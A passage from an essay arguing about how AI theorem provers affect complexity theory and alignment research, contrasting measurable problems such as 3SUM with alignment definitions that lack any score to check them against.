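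Predictions of this kind have not held up well. In February 2026 the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, who thought mathematics was safe because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed, but compared AI to an early-career graduate student and warned that this could change quickly. Eight months later a model succeeded with an approach that two leading theorists had tried and failed to make work. It is debatable whether a clever change to a 1982 algorithm counts as a new idea, but it is certainly more than most graduate students achieve.

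The best reply is that the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* had a way to measure each of the ten failures, so they could try something, see the score and try again. The 3SUM result had an even clearer test, because an algorithm either beats $n^2$ or doesn't. A proposed definition of alignment has no such score. A prover can show that a definition is contradictory, impossible to meet or satisfied by an obviously bad system, which would be very useful. But a definition could pass all those checks and still leave out something people care about, and no proof would reveal the omission unless somebody had stated what was missing.

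A narrower form of the claim that problems stay scarce looks right for now. The scarce skill is recognising whether a precise statement captures the original worry, and theorists aren't the only people who have it. Demographers explained what the census definition would do to small places, and an alignment researcher may be better placed than a complexity theorist to notice that a theorem about debate assumes away the dangerous case. Theorists are still better at seeing which statements could lead to a theorem, though AI provers that are cheap to run will probably erode that advantage first.
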